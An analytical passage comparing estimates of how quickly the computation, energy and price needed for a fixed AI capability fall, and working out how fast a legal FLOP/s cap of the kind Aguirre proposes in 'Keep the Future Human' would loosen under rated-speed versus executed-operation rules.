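The preprint covers 29 base models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available rose from below 0.1 with Meta's first Llama model in February 2023 to about 3 with Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, doubling about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about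 11 each year. Conventional models use every parameter for each token, so FLOP per token falls just as fast.

The estimate involves a lot of extrapolation. A density of 3 for Gemma-2-9B implies a reference model with 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model in the first step. The longest training run in that step used about 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the trillion assumed in the calculation. However, the researchers checked the second curve on larger models left out of the fit, and it predicted their scores well. Contamination is a more serious problem. The researchers preferred scores from developers' own reports, and they acknowledge that many developers mix material resembling the tests into their training data. As in a price series, one inflated score can steepen the trend.

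The law's biggest limitation as a measure of computation per task is that it doesn't account for the number of tokens. The researchers left out reasoning models and proposed that future work define density by inference FLOP instead of parameters.

The researchers attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers have therefore used more computation in training to reduce the computation needed for each later use. Shrinking a finished model doesn't reliably increase density. Of the compressed models in the preprint, made by distillation or by removing parts of a larger network, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that the others needed more training.

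The law also fails for factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning. If the Densing Law applied, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, and the interval includes zero. This finding limits the law's scope, although Li presents it as a falsification. It doesn't overturn the law's results on reasoning and programming, which Li accepts. The slow fall in the price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score is consistent with the finding.

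A model may still need less computation to use a fixed amount of knowledge. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict knowledge better than active parameters do. These models can store facts in parameters that are inactive for most tokens, which takes more memory but little extra computation.

### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured electricity use instead of counting operations. They ran small models, with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million chat and reasoning queries and divided accuracy by the average power draw in watts. For the trend they paired one leading small model with one leading chip each year:

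| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, or 2.3× a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips.

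The factor of 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3%, and doesn't show how much less energy the same accuracy would have needed. Accuracy can rise only another 1.4-fold before it reaches 100%, so this trend can't continue for long. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1× as similar to their own estimate of 3× a year. But it covers two years, so the annual rate is about 1.8×, and it measures something different, so it doesn't independently support their estimate.

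Accuracy per watt also doesn't measure how much energy a task takes, because power is energy per second. A chip that draws half the power but takes three times as long looks better per watt, even though it uses 50% more energy for each answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold. Better chips account for a factor of 5.9, mostly because they finish sooner, and better models again account for a factor of 3.1. The comparison uses one model and one chip per year, so the result also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers picked.

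One simulation in the study estimates the computation saved by sending the easier queries to four smaller models instead of sending all 80.2 million to one large model, Qwen3-235B. Sorting every query correctly would cut computation by 77%, and sorting 80% of them correctly would cut it by 62%. A provider can make this saving only once, but doesn't need a new model to do so.

### Why training computation is a different quantity

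Many published rates in FLOP measure how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given score falls. The standard reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports the study's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2× to 6×.

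Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is training computation and b is the quality of a developer's methods. It estimates that b rises by 0.297 a year and that k is 0.168. C therefore stays constant if ln(F) falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 each year, so the computation needed becomes about 6× smaller annually. The estimate of k is the weak point because it comes from only 12 Llama models.

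*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate, 16× to 60× a year. Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the standard method for prices to models from 2023 to 2025, but replaced dollars with Epoch AI's estimates of training computation. Scher measured capability by scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median rate across the scores was 16×, and an average using Scher's own weights was nearly 60×.

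Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah's other objections are harder to answer. The rates for individual scores ran from about 2× to 30,000×, a sign that the method is unstable. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and more of them are reasoning models, which replace some training computation with computation when the model is used. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks as an important limitation. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, equivalent to about 20× from Scher and 13× from Shah.

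Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. It warns that one estimate could be up to nine times too high because of the common assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Some of the measured progress may also come from the growing size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the computation needed for a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP by as little as 20-fold, where Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. At large scale, most of the gain came from switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

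These rates matter for laws that regulate training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites a range of 3× to 60×, points out that a legal threshold on training computation has to fall as training gets more efficient. The rates don't carry over to a limit on running AI, because developers can use more computation in training to need less when running the model, or the reverse. Training computation is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Suppose one model has 10 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens, while another has 5 billion parameters and needs 4 trillion tokens to reach the same score. Training the smaller model takes twice as much computation, but running it takes half as much per token.

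Even without such a trade, the two rates would differ. If developers always use the same number of training tokens per parameter, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 16-fold fall in training computation then means only a fourfold fall in parameters, and so in FLOP per token. Similarly, a 3× annual fall in training computation would correspond to a 1.7× fall in the computation needed to run the model, and 60× would correspond to 7.7×. These figures are only illustrative, because developers haven't kept the ratio fixed, as Llama's jump from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion training tokens shows.

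Scher's comparison of two Qwen models shows that dollar cost and computation can move in opposite directions. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation. It cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens at about the same price per token. Its FLOP per answer may well have been lower, though, because it has 3 billion active parameters, compared with 72 billion in the older model, and would have to write 24 times as many tokens to use as much computation.

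Similar numbers are therefore weak evidence of agreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is for training, while the 7½-month figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for inference. Training and inference rates need not be equal, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match between them as agreement.

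### How close each estimate comes to FLOP per task

| Estimate | What falls or rises | Annual factor | Why it differs from FLOP per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight frontier | Hardware-adjusted cost of a test | 3.2× (GPQA Diamond), 3.3× (AIME) | Infers computation from prices |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all open-weight models | Hardware-adjusted cost of a test | 0.85× (GPQA Diamond), 1.9× (AIME) | Also includes models that are poor value |
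| *Densing Law of LLMs*, published version | Parameters needed for a score | about 11× | Ignores the number of tokens |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Accuracy per watt | 2.3× | Includes better chips, and accuracy isn't fixed |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training computation | 2.7× | Measures training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training computation | 6× | Measures training |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training computation | 10× | Measures training |
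| MIRI | Training computation | 16× to 60× | Measures training |

The open-weight frontier estimates come closest, because they include both the number of tokens and the cost per token. The Densing Law is the best evidence on FLOP per token. If both are right, models would have to write about 3.4 times as many tokens each year to reach the same score. The growth of reasoning makes that plausible for some tasks but not all, since token use at a fixed score fell on FrontierMath. Inflated scores among the densest models could also explain part of the gap between the two.

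Counting computation directly would settle much of this. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of active parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues already have token counts for the models in their regressions. Multiplying the two would give FLOP per test without assumptions about prices, margins or chips.

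## Whether the rate holds steady over time

An annual reduction factor is an average over the period of the data, and the published estimates cover different periods. In order of date, the main ones are:

| Period | Source and threshold | Measure | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | Appenzeller, GPT-3's level on MMLU | List price | 10× |
| Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | Epoch AI, median of 21 series | List price | 50× |
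| Jan 2024 to Feb 2025 | Epoch AI, median without older prices | List price | 200× |
| Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues, price-performance frontier | Cost of a test | 5.3× (GPQA Diamond), 11.7× (AIME) |
| Apr to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI, 27% on FrontierMath | Cost of a test | 5.2× |
| Jan 2025 to July 2026 | Zhu, cheapest model above a fixed level | List price | 1.6× or 2.3× |
| Nov 2025 to July 2026 | ARC Prize, 24% or more on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | about 9× |

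The rates peak in 2024 and are much lower afterwards. But the rows also differ in what they measure and which scores they use, so the dates may not be the reason for the difference.

The longest price history is for matching GPT-3's score on MMLU. That price fell from $60 in November 2021 to at most $2.00 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a rate of 13× a year. By October 2024, 19 months later, it had fallen to $0.07, or 8× a year. Since then it can't have fallen much faster than 4× a year, because the cheapest of the 318 models Du looked up in March 2026 cost $0.01.

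The 13× figure depends on the start date. Appenzeller counts from November 2021, when GPT-3 became publicly accessible, but Du records the same $60 price in June 2020. Counting from June 2020 gives 3.4× a year.

The difference in dates can't fully explain why Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines than Epoch AI. They found that the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3× a year, or about 14-fold over their 19 months. Epoch AI's data overlap with the first ten of those months. At Epoch AI's median rate of 50× a year, prices would have fallen 26-fold in those ten months, and at 200× a year they would have fallen 83-fold. Costs would then have had to rise again by November 2025 for the total fall to be only 14-fold, so the choice of scores and models must matter too. On AIME, the difference in dates could be the whole explanation. A rate of 11.7× a year comes to 49-fold over 19 months,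 which is consistent with a 26-fold fall in the first ten months and a much slower decline afterward.

### A possible break in May 2024

Du used a Chow test to look for a date when the trend in list prices changed. The test compares one line fitted to all the prices on a logarithmic scale with separate lines fitted before and after a chosen date. The F-statistic measures how much better the two lines fit. Du calculated it for each candidate date and found the highest value, 5.74, at May 1, 2024, with 16 prices before that date and 44 after. The reported p-value is 0.005.

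Du attributes the break to a price war between American and Chinese companies, which sped up the gradual decline that technology had been driving. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market with DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14. GPT-4o mini followed in July at $0.15.

The reported p-value overstates the evidence because it assumes the break date was chosen in advance. Du picked the date with the highest F-statistic, and the highest of many can be large by chance. For a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the standard 5% threshold is about 5.86, and the break's F-statistic is just below it.

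The test also pools models from all price tiers, so a wave of small, cheap models after May 2024 could produce a break even if no existing capability became cheaper. At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, most of the price drop came in the six months up to May 10, 2024, which is nearly the opposite of the timing Du describes.

Du's other evidence on timing is an index of how much quality a dollar buys. It rose 2.13-fold between early 2023 and early 2024, then 4.11-fold by late 2024, but only 1.035-fold in the year after that. The yearly rates are about 2.1×, 6.6× and 1.04×, and Du describes the last period as market stabilization. The three increases multiply to only about 9-fold, while Du reports a 140-fold fall in cost at equal quality over the same period, so the index is better evidence of when prices fell than of how far they fell. It also can't separate the effect of competition on prices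 from the effect of technology.

### Prices in 2026

None of Epoch AI's 21 price series can have kept falling at the median rate of 50× a year. The highest final price in any of them was $0.18, in February 2025. Even a drop from that price to the $0.01 in Du's list from March 2026 would be only about 14× a year.

More recent prices for three well-known capability levels, in dollars per million tokens, give these rates:

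| Level | Starting price | Later price | Fall | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $0.12 blended (Phi 4, Dec 2024) | $0.01 or more (Mar 2026) | at most 12-fold in 15½ months | at most 6.9× |
| o1 | $15.00 input (o1, Dec 2024) | $0.55 input (DeepSeek's R1, Jan 2025) | 27-fold in under two months | period too short |
| GPT-5 | $10.00 output (GPT-5, Aug 2025) | $4.00 output (Kimi K2.6, May 2026) | 2.5-fold in 9½ months | 3.2× |

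For GPT-4's level, 6.9× is an upper limit because the one-cent models may not match GPT-4. It is still far below the 40× a year that Epoch AI measured up to December 2024. But companies have little reason to compete by cutting a price this close to zero, so the cost of running such models may have fallen faster than the price.

Nearly all the known price decline at o1's level came at once, when R1 offered roughly similar performance. In Zhu's series, the closest later one, the price of meeting a somewhat lower standard fell 2.3× a year up to July 2026.

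The figure for GPT-5 uses a comparison from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPT-5 scores close to that. A cheaper model may reach this level, in which case 3.2× is too low. On the other hand, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, the cost of generating the tokens fell only from $5 to $4, or 1.3× a year.

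A capability's age may matter as much as the calendar year. GPT-5's level of performance on GPQA Diamond has become cheaper at about the pace GPT-4's did at the same age. The price of matching GPT-4 fell 2.5-fold in the first 9½ months, from $37.50 to $15.00. The exceptions are GPT-4o and o1, and the price of matching GPT-4o fell 62-fold in less time.

Other evidence from 2026 is less consistent with a general slowdown. The cost of an ARC-AGI-2 task fell about 9× a year, and Epoch AI's September estimate of 13× is higher than its February estimate of 5× to 10×.

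### Why the decline could slow

Some cost reductions can be repeated only a few times. Appenzeller estimates that moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic improves performance at least fourfold. Spread over three years, a fourfold gain would contribute 1.6× a year, and without it a tenfold yearly decline in cost would be 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's calculations already assume 4-bit parameters for Kimi K2.6, and only two more halvings would reduce each parameter to a single bit.

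Models can't shrink indefinitely either. Appenzeller points to a 1-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. Another 175-fold reduction would leave fewer than 6 million parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* reports training models about that small, which scored little better than guessing. Old capability levels reach this limit first. Newer capabilities usually appear first in large models, which leaves more room for reductions, though Epoch AI expects that general work as an agent also has a minimum model size.

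A shortage of chips could keep prices high even if models become more efficient. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The total is about 20 billion when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, but only 500 million with 128,000 input tokens, as in a long coding session, because the chips must process and keep track of much more text. This capacity grows about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, growing about 10× a year.

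The ratio of demand to supply therefore grows by a factor of about 2.9 each year. With short requests and the lowest demand estimate, demand would take more than four years to match supply. With the longest requests and the highest estimate, demand is already eight times supply.

The growth rate for demand is uncertain because it is based largely on the number of tokens that Google and other companies process. People use more tokens partly because prices have fallen, and the counts combine small and large models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which summarized the analysis in June, describes the series containing the analysis as informal and opinionated. Supply has also grown faster by a newer measure. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for raw computing power. Demand for chips still exceeded supply.

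A shortage would probably affect the largest models first. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025 and $30 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, although GPT-5.5 is more capable. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller models that will soon match today's best, so the price of a fixed capability could keep falling during a shortage.

### Why the decline could speed up

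AI systems now do some of the research that could make AI cheaper to run. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. These results suggest that AI could write better inference software, but they don't measure how much it has already lowered costs.

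Better software can speed up the same model on the same chips only by a limited amount. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The calculations best matched the tests when the software was assumed to use 65% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With perfect software, the model would therefore run about 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 times as fast where memory is. The memory figure also includes time spent sending data between chips, some of which is unavoidable. To speed up the decline in cost for years, AI systems would also have to help design more efficient models or chips.

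### What pretraining loss shows about running costs

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token predicted with 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and one predicted with 90% has a loss of 0.11.

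*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, found that loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. It used loss figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code set aside for the purpose. Separate lines fitted to the two periods show loss falling by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year afterwards. The probability a model typically gave the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before and 17% a year after.

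This pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The timing fits OpenAI's description of a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years' work. The measurements may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test sample is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the loss.

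Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't necessarily make AI cheaper to run. A developer can lower the loss by building a larger model, which needs more computation per token. Better training methods or more data can also let a smaller model reach the old loss, which reduces running costs. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which happened, because it gives neither the models' sizes nor the computation used to train them.

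Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Reinforcement learning also affects how many tokens a model uses to answer a question, and so the cost of the answer.

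METR's and Epoch AI's capability measures show no break like the one in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If that is right, a lower loss could come with longer or shorter answers, and cost could rise or fall.

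Past prices confirm that the connection is loose. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the fastest price declines on record. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, which allows a rough comparison at a fixed loss. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens in February 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30. Input prices therefore fell by a factor of about 10 a year, and output prices by a factor of about 4.

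## How quickly a fixed FLOP/s cap loosens

A method that lets a small model do a larger model's work saves customers money and also lets an AI system do more within a legal limit on computation. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed such limits to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. How long these limits would work depends on how fast the computation needed for a given task falls.

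### Aguirre's proposal

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets out the detailed plan for not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aguirre defines as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The plan would impose hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, including the training of the model that produced it, and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which any AI system runs. Both numbers are starting values that governments could adjust. Developers would also have to report every model above a hundredth of either cap (10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

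Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200s, which cost about $5 million. The cap on running speed is 100 times that, so it corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s, which would cost about $500 million at the same price.

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* describe one way the caps could come into force. The United States would ask companies to stop training runs above the limit, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. An international agency would oversee the caps. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could show that their systems were safe.

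Aguirre recognizes that efficiency gains threaten the plan. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He warns that if the most capable AI systems improved as fast, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long". At 2.5× a year, an unchanged cap would permit about ten times as much work after two and a half years and about a hundred times as much after five. Image recognition is a narrow task, so the rates for language models are a better guide.

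### Deriving the loosening rate

The work that a system can do under a FLOP/s cap is

tasks per second = cap ÷ FLOP per task

If a task takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s permits 100,000 tasks per second. If better models can do the same task with a third of the computation, the cap permits 300,000. When the computation per task falls by a factor of r each year, the permitted work grows by the same factor, so r is the loosening rate. The cap permits ten times as much work after ln 10 ÷ ln r years.

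Price doesn't appear in this formula, so a fall in price loosens the cap only to the extent that it comes from using less computation. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49× a year, leaves 8.7×. The cap loosens even more slowly if profit margins shrank or providers used their chips more fully.

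The loosening rate could even be close to 1×, meaning no loosening, for tasks on which newer models write much longer answers. This is one reason not to infer the rate from token prices. Another is Zhu's finding, based on weak evidence, that the price of a completed task had stopped falling.

Cheaper chips make the cap easier to reach. If hardware costs fall by a factor of 1.49 each year, the $500 million of hardware needed to run a system at the cap would cost about $150 million after three years. More organizations could then afford such a system, but each system could do no more work than before.

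The cap also doesn't limit the number of systems. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips and 21,000 racks of its GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Their combined speed in 4-bit arithmetic is about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough for about 420 systems at the cap. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

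### Rated speed or executed operations

A chip's rated speed is the number of operations it could perform per second if its arithmetic units were never idle. They are idle much of the time, so a regulator has to decide whether to count the rated speed or only the operations the chip actually performs.

Aguirre's appendix uses both executed operations and rated speed. It defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs, which counts executed operations. But for a single model running steadily, it approximates this rate by the total speed of the cluster of chips. It also requires stricter verification of any cluster "capable of executing" 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is a test of rated speed.

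The two rules can give very different results because generating text depends heavily on memory. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the earlier text. Epoch AI calculates that when a GB200 rack writes 1,000 tokens for a single user of Kimi K2.6, moving the data takes about 870 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than one millisecond. One fetch of the parameters can serve many users, but in this calculation arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when about 870 users share the rack.

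Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually use. If the cap applies to rated speed, the formula becomes

tasks per second = cap × utilization ÷ FLOP per task

Faster memory, better networking and better software raise utilization, which loosens a cap on rated speed but not a cap on executed operations.

Recent data suggest that this effect can be large. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index scores chips in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× while 8-bit computing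 capacity had grown 2.6×. Chips with the same total rated speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

If that gain continued, a cap on rated speed would loosen much faster than a cap on executed operations:

| Yearly fall in FLOP per task | Loosening rate, executed operations | Time to tenfold | Loosening rate, rated speed | Time to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
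| 1.7× | 1.7× | 4.3 years | 3.0× | 2.1 years |
| 3× | 3× | 2.1 years | 5.3× | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 10× | 1.0 years | 17.7× | 0.8 years |

The gain can't continue for long, because utilization can't exceed 100%, and a system that starts at 10% would reach that limit in about four years. The 1.8 figure also comes from a single year and describes the world's whole stock of chips, so a developer that already had the newest chips would have gained less. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that memory bandwidth (how fast chips can fetch data) was growing 4.1× a year and computing power 3.4×, a much smaller difference.

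A cap on rated speed can be more restrictive with newer chips. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. The cap permits about 139 GB200 racks or 93 GB300 racks, so a developer who switched to the newer chips would lose a third of their total memory bandwidth. For work limited by memory, the older chips would be better under the cap.

The counting rule would also affect how engineers design AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding lets a rack produce 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, but it does extra arithmetic on drafts that are rejected. That makes it attractive if the cap limits rated speed but wasteful if the cap limits executed operations. The same is true of Kimi K2.6's form of attention, which does about four times as much arithmetic as the standard design to fetch less data.

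Rated speed is easier to verify than executed operations, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Counting executed operations requires a trustworthy meter on every chip. A cap on executed operations also permits far more hardware at the start. At 10% utilization, a developer could install chips rated at 10²¹ FLOP/s in total and execute only 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

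A FLOP can involve numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second, so a law that caps FLOP/s also needs to specify the number format.

Aguirre equates 100 B200s with 1,000 H100s, but this compares the chips in different number formats. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A B200 performs 10¹⁶ in 4-bit arithmetic, but only about a quarter of that in 16-bit. The cap therefore permits 10,000 B200s if their speed is measured in 4-bit arithmetic, or about 40,000 if it is measured in 16-bit.

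If the law defines the cap by 16-bit speed, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can perform up to four times as many operations under the same cap. Spread over three years, the full fourfold gain would multiply the yearly loosening rate by about 1.6, raising a rate of 3× to 4.8×. If the law instead counts operations in every format equally, the switch doesn't loosen the cap.

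A rule based only on 16-bit speed would also miss part of the progress in chips. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit performance rose by 36% a year and that number formats designed for AI brought further gains. One system can also mix formats. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit arithmetic for parameters and 8-bit for attention.

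### A million copies under the cap

Suppose a regulator caps rated speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A developer runs a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters at 10% utilization, and each copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second:

1. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
2. The chips execute 10% of 10²⁰, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
3. They generate 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second.
4. At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for one million copies.

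Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's chips allow a rough check of the one million figure. With short requests, those chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second. Split equally among the 420 capped systems, that would be enough for each to run about 950,000 copies. With the 128,000-token inputs typical of long coding sessions, each could run only about 24,000. These estimates are for Kimi K2.6, which has about a third as many active parameters as the model in the example, so one million is on the high side. But the loosening rate multiplies the number of copies by the same factor whatever the starting number.

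The next table fixes utilization at 10% and uses three loosening rates based on the results of Gundlach and colleagues. The 1.7× rate is their slowest price decline within any band of scores, 3× is their estimate for open-weight models after adjusting for hardware, and 10× is the top of their range for price declines. The 10× rate would hold only if the whole price decline came from using less computation.

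| Loosening rate | Copies after three years | Cap that keeps the number at one million after one, two and three years (FLOP/s) | Time to a tenfold loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 5 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁹, 3.5 × 10¹⁹, 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 27 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁹, 1.1 × 10¹⁹, 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1 billion | 10¹⁹, 10¹⁸, 10¹⁷ | 1.0 years |

Lowering the cap to keep pace with efficiency gains would be hard on anyone who had invested in hardware. If the cap fell by a factor of 3 each year, the owner of 10,000 B200s running at the cap could use only about 370 of them in one system after three years.

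The plan's lower thresholds would have to fall too. Aguirre would exempt models from the strictest legal liability if they stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. Once the cap has loosened tenfold, a system that does as much as the cap originally allowed could qualify for that exemption. After a hundredfold loosening, such a system would need only 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the level at which reporting begins. A hundredfold loosening takes 8.7 years at 1.7× a year, 4.2 years at 3× and two years at 10×.

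### More copies or faster ones

A million copies count as one system only if they work together. Aguirre applies the rate limit to a system of connected neural networks and other software. His definition counts only computation that could have influenced a given output, so a million unrelated conversations would each have their own low rate. Measuring the speed of the whole cluster would count them as one system.

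Extra copies help most with work that divides into independent parts, such as reading a million documents, and less when each step depends on the one before. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one copy, so going from one million copies to 27 million would make almost no difference.

Running each copy faster would speed up the sequential part, and the cap hardly restricts this. One copy of the model in the example, writing 1,000 tokens per second, uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or two millionths of the cap. Memory and communication between chips limit its speed long before the cap does.

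Processing each request faster reduces the hardware's total output. Nexithon Technologies reports two November 2026 results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per request. The fivefold gain in speed per request came with a 61-fold fall in total output.

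Under a cap on rated speed, a developer who wants fast copies has to give up most of the others. A cap on executed operations doesn't count idle arithmetic units, so the developer can buy more chips and run fast copies without giving up the others. If the aim is to stop AI from operating too quickly, rated speed is the better quantity to cap, even though progress in memory and networking loosens that cap faster. Aguirre also lists a direct limit on a model's speed among the controls that hardware could enforce, for example by restricting which chips can communicate.

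Models that need fewer tokens also finish sooner. At the same speed per token, GPT-5.2 would finish FrontierMath in less than an eighth of the time o4-mini needed for the same score.

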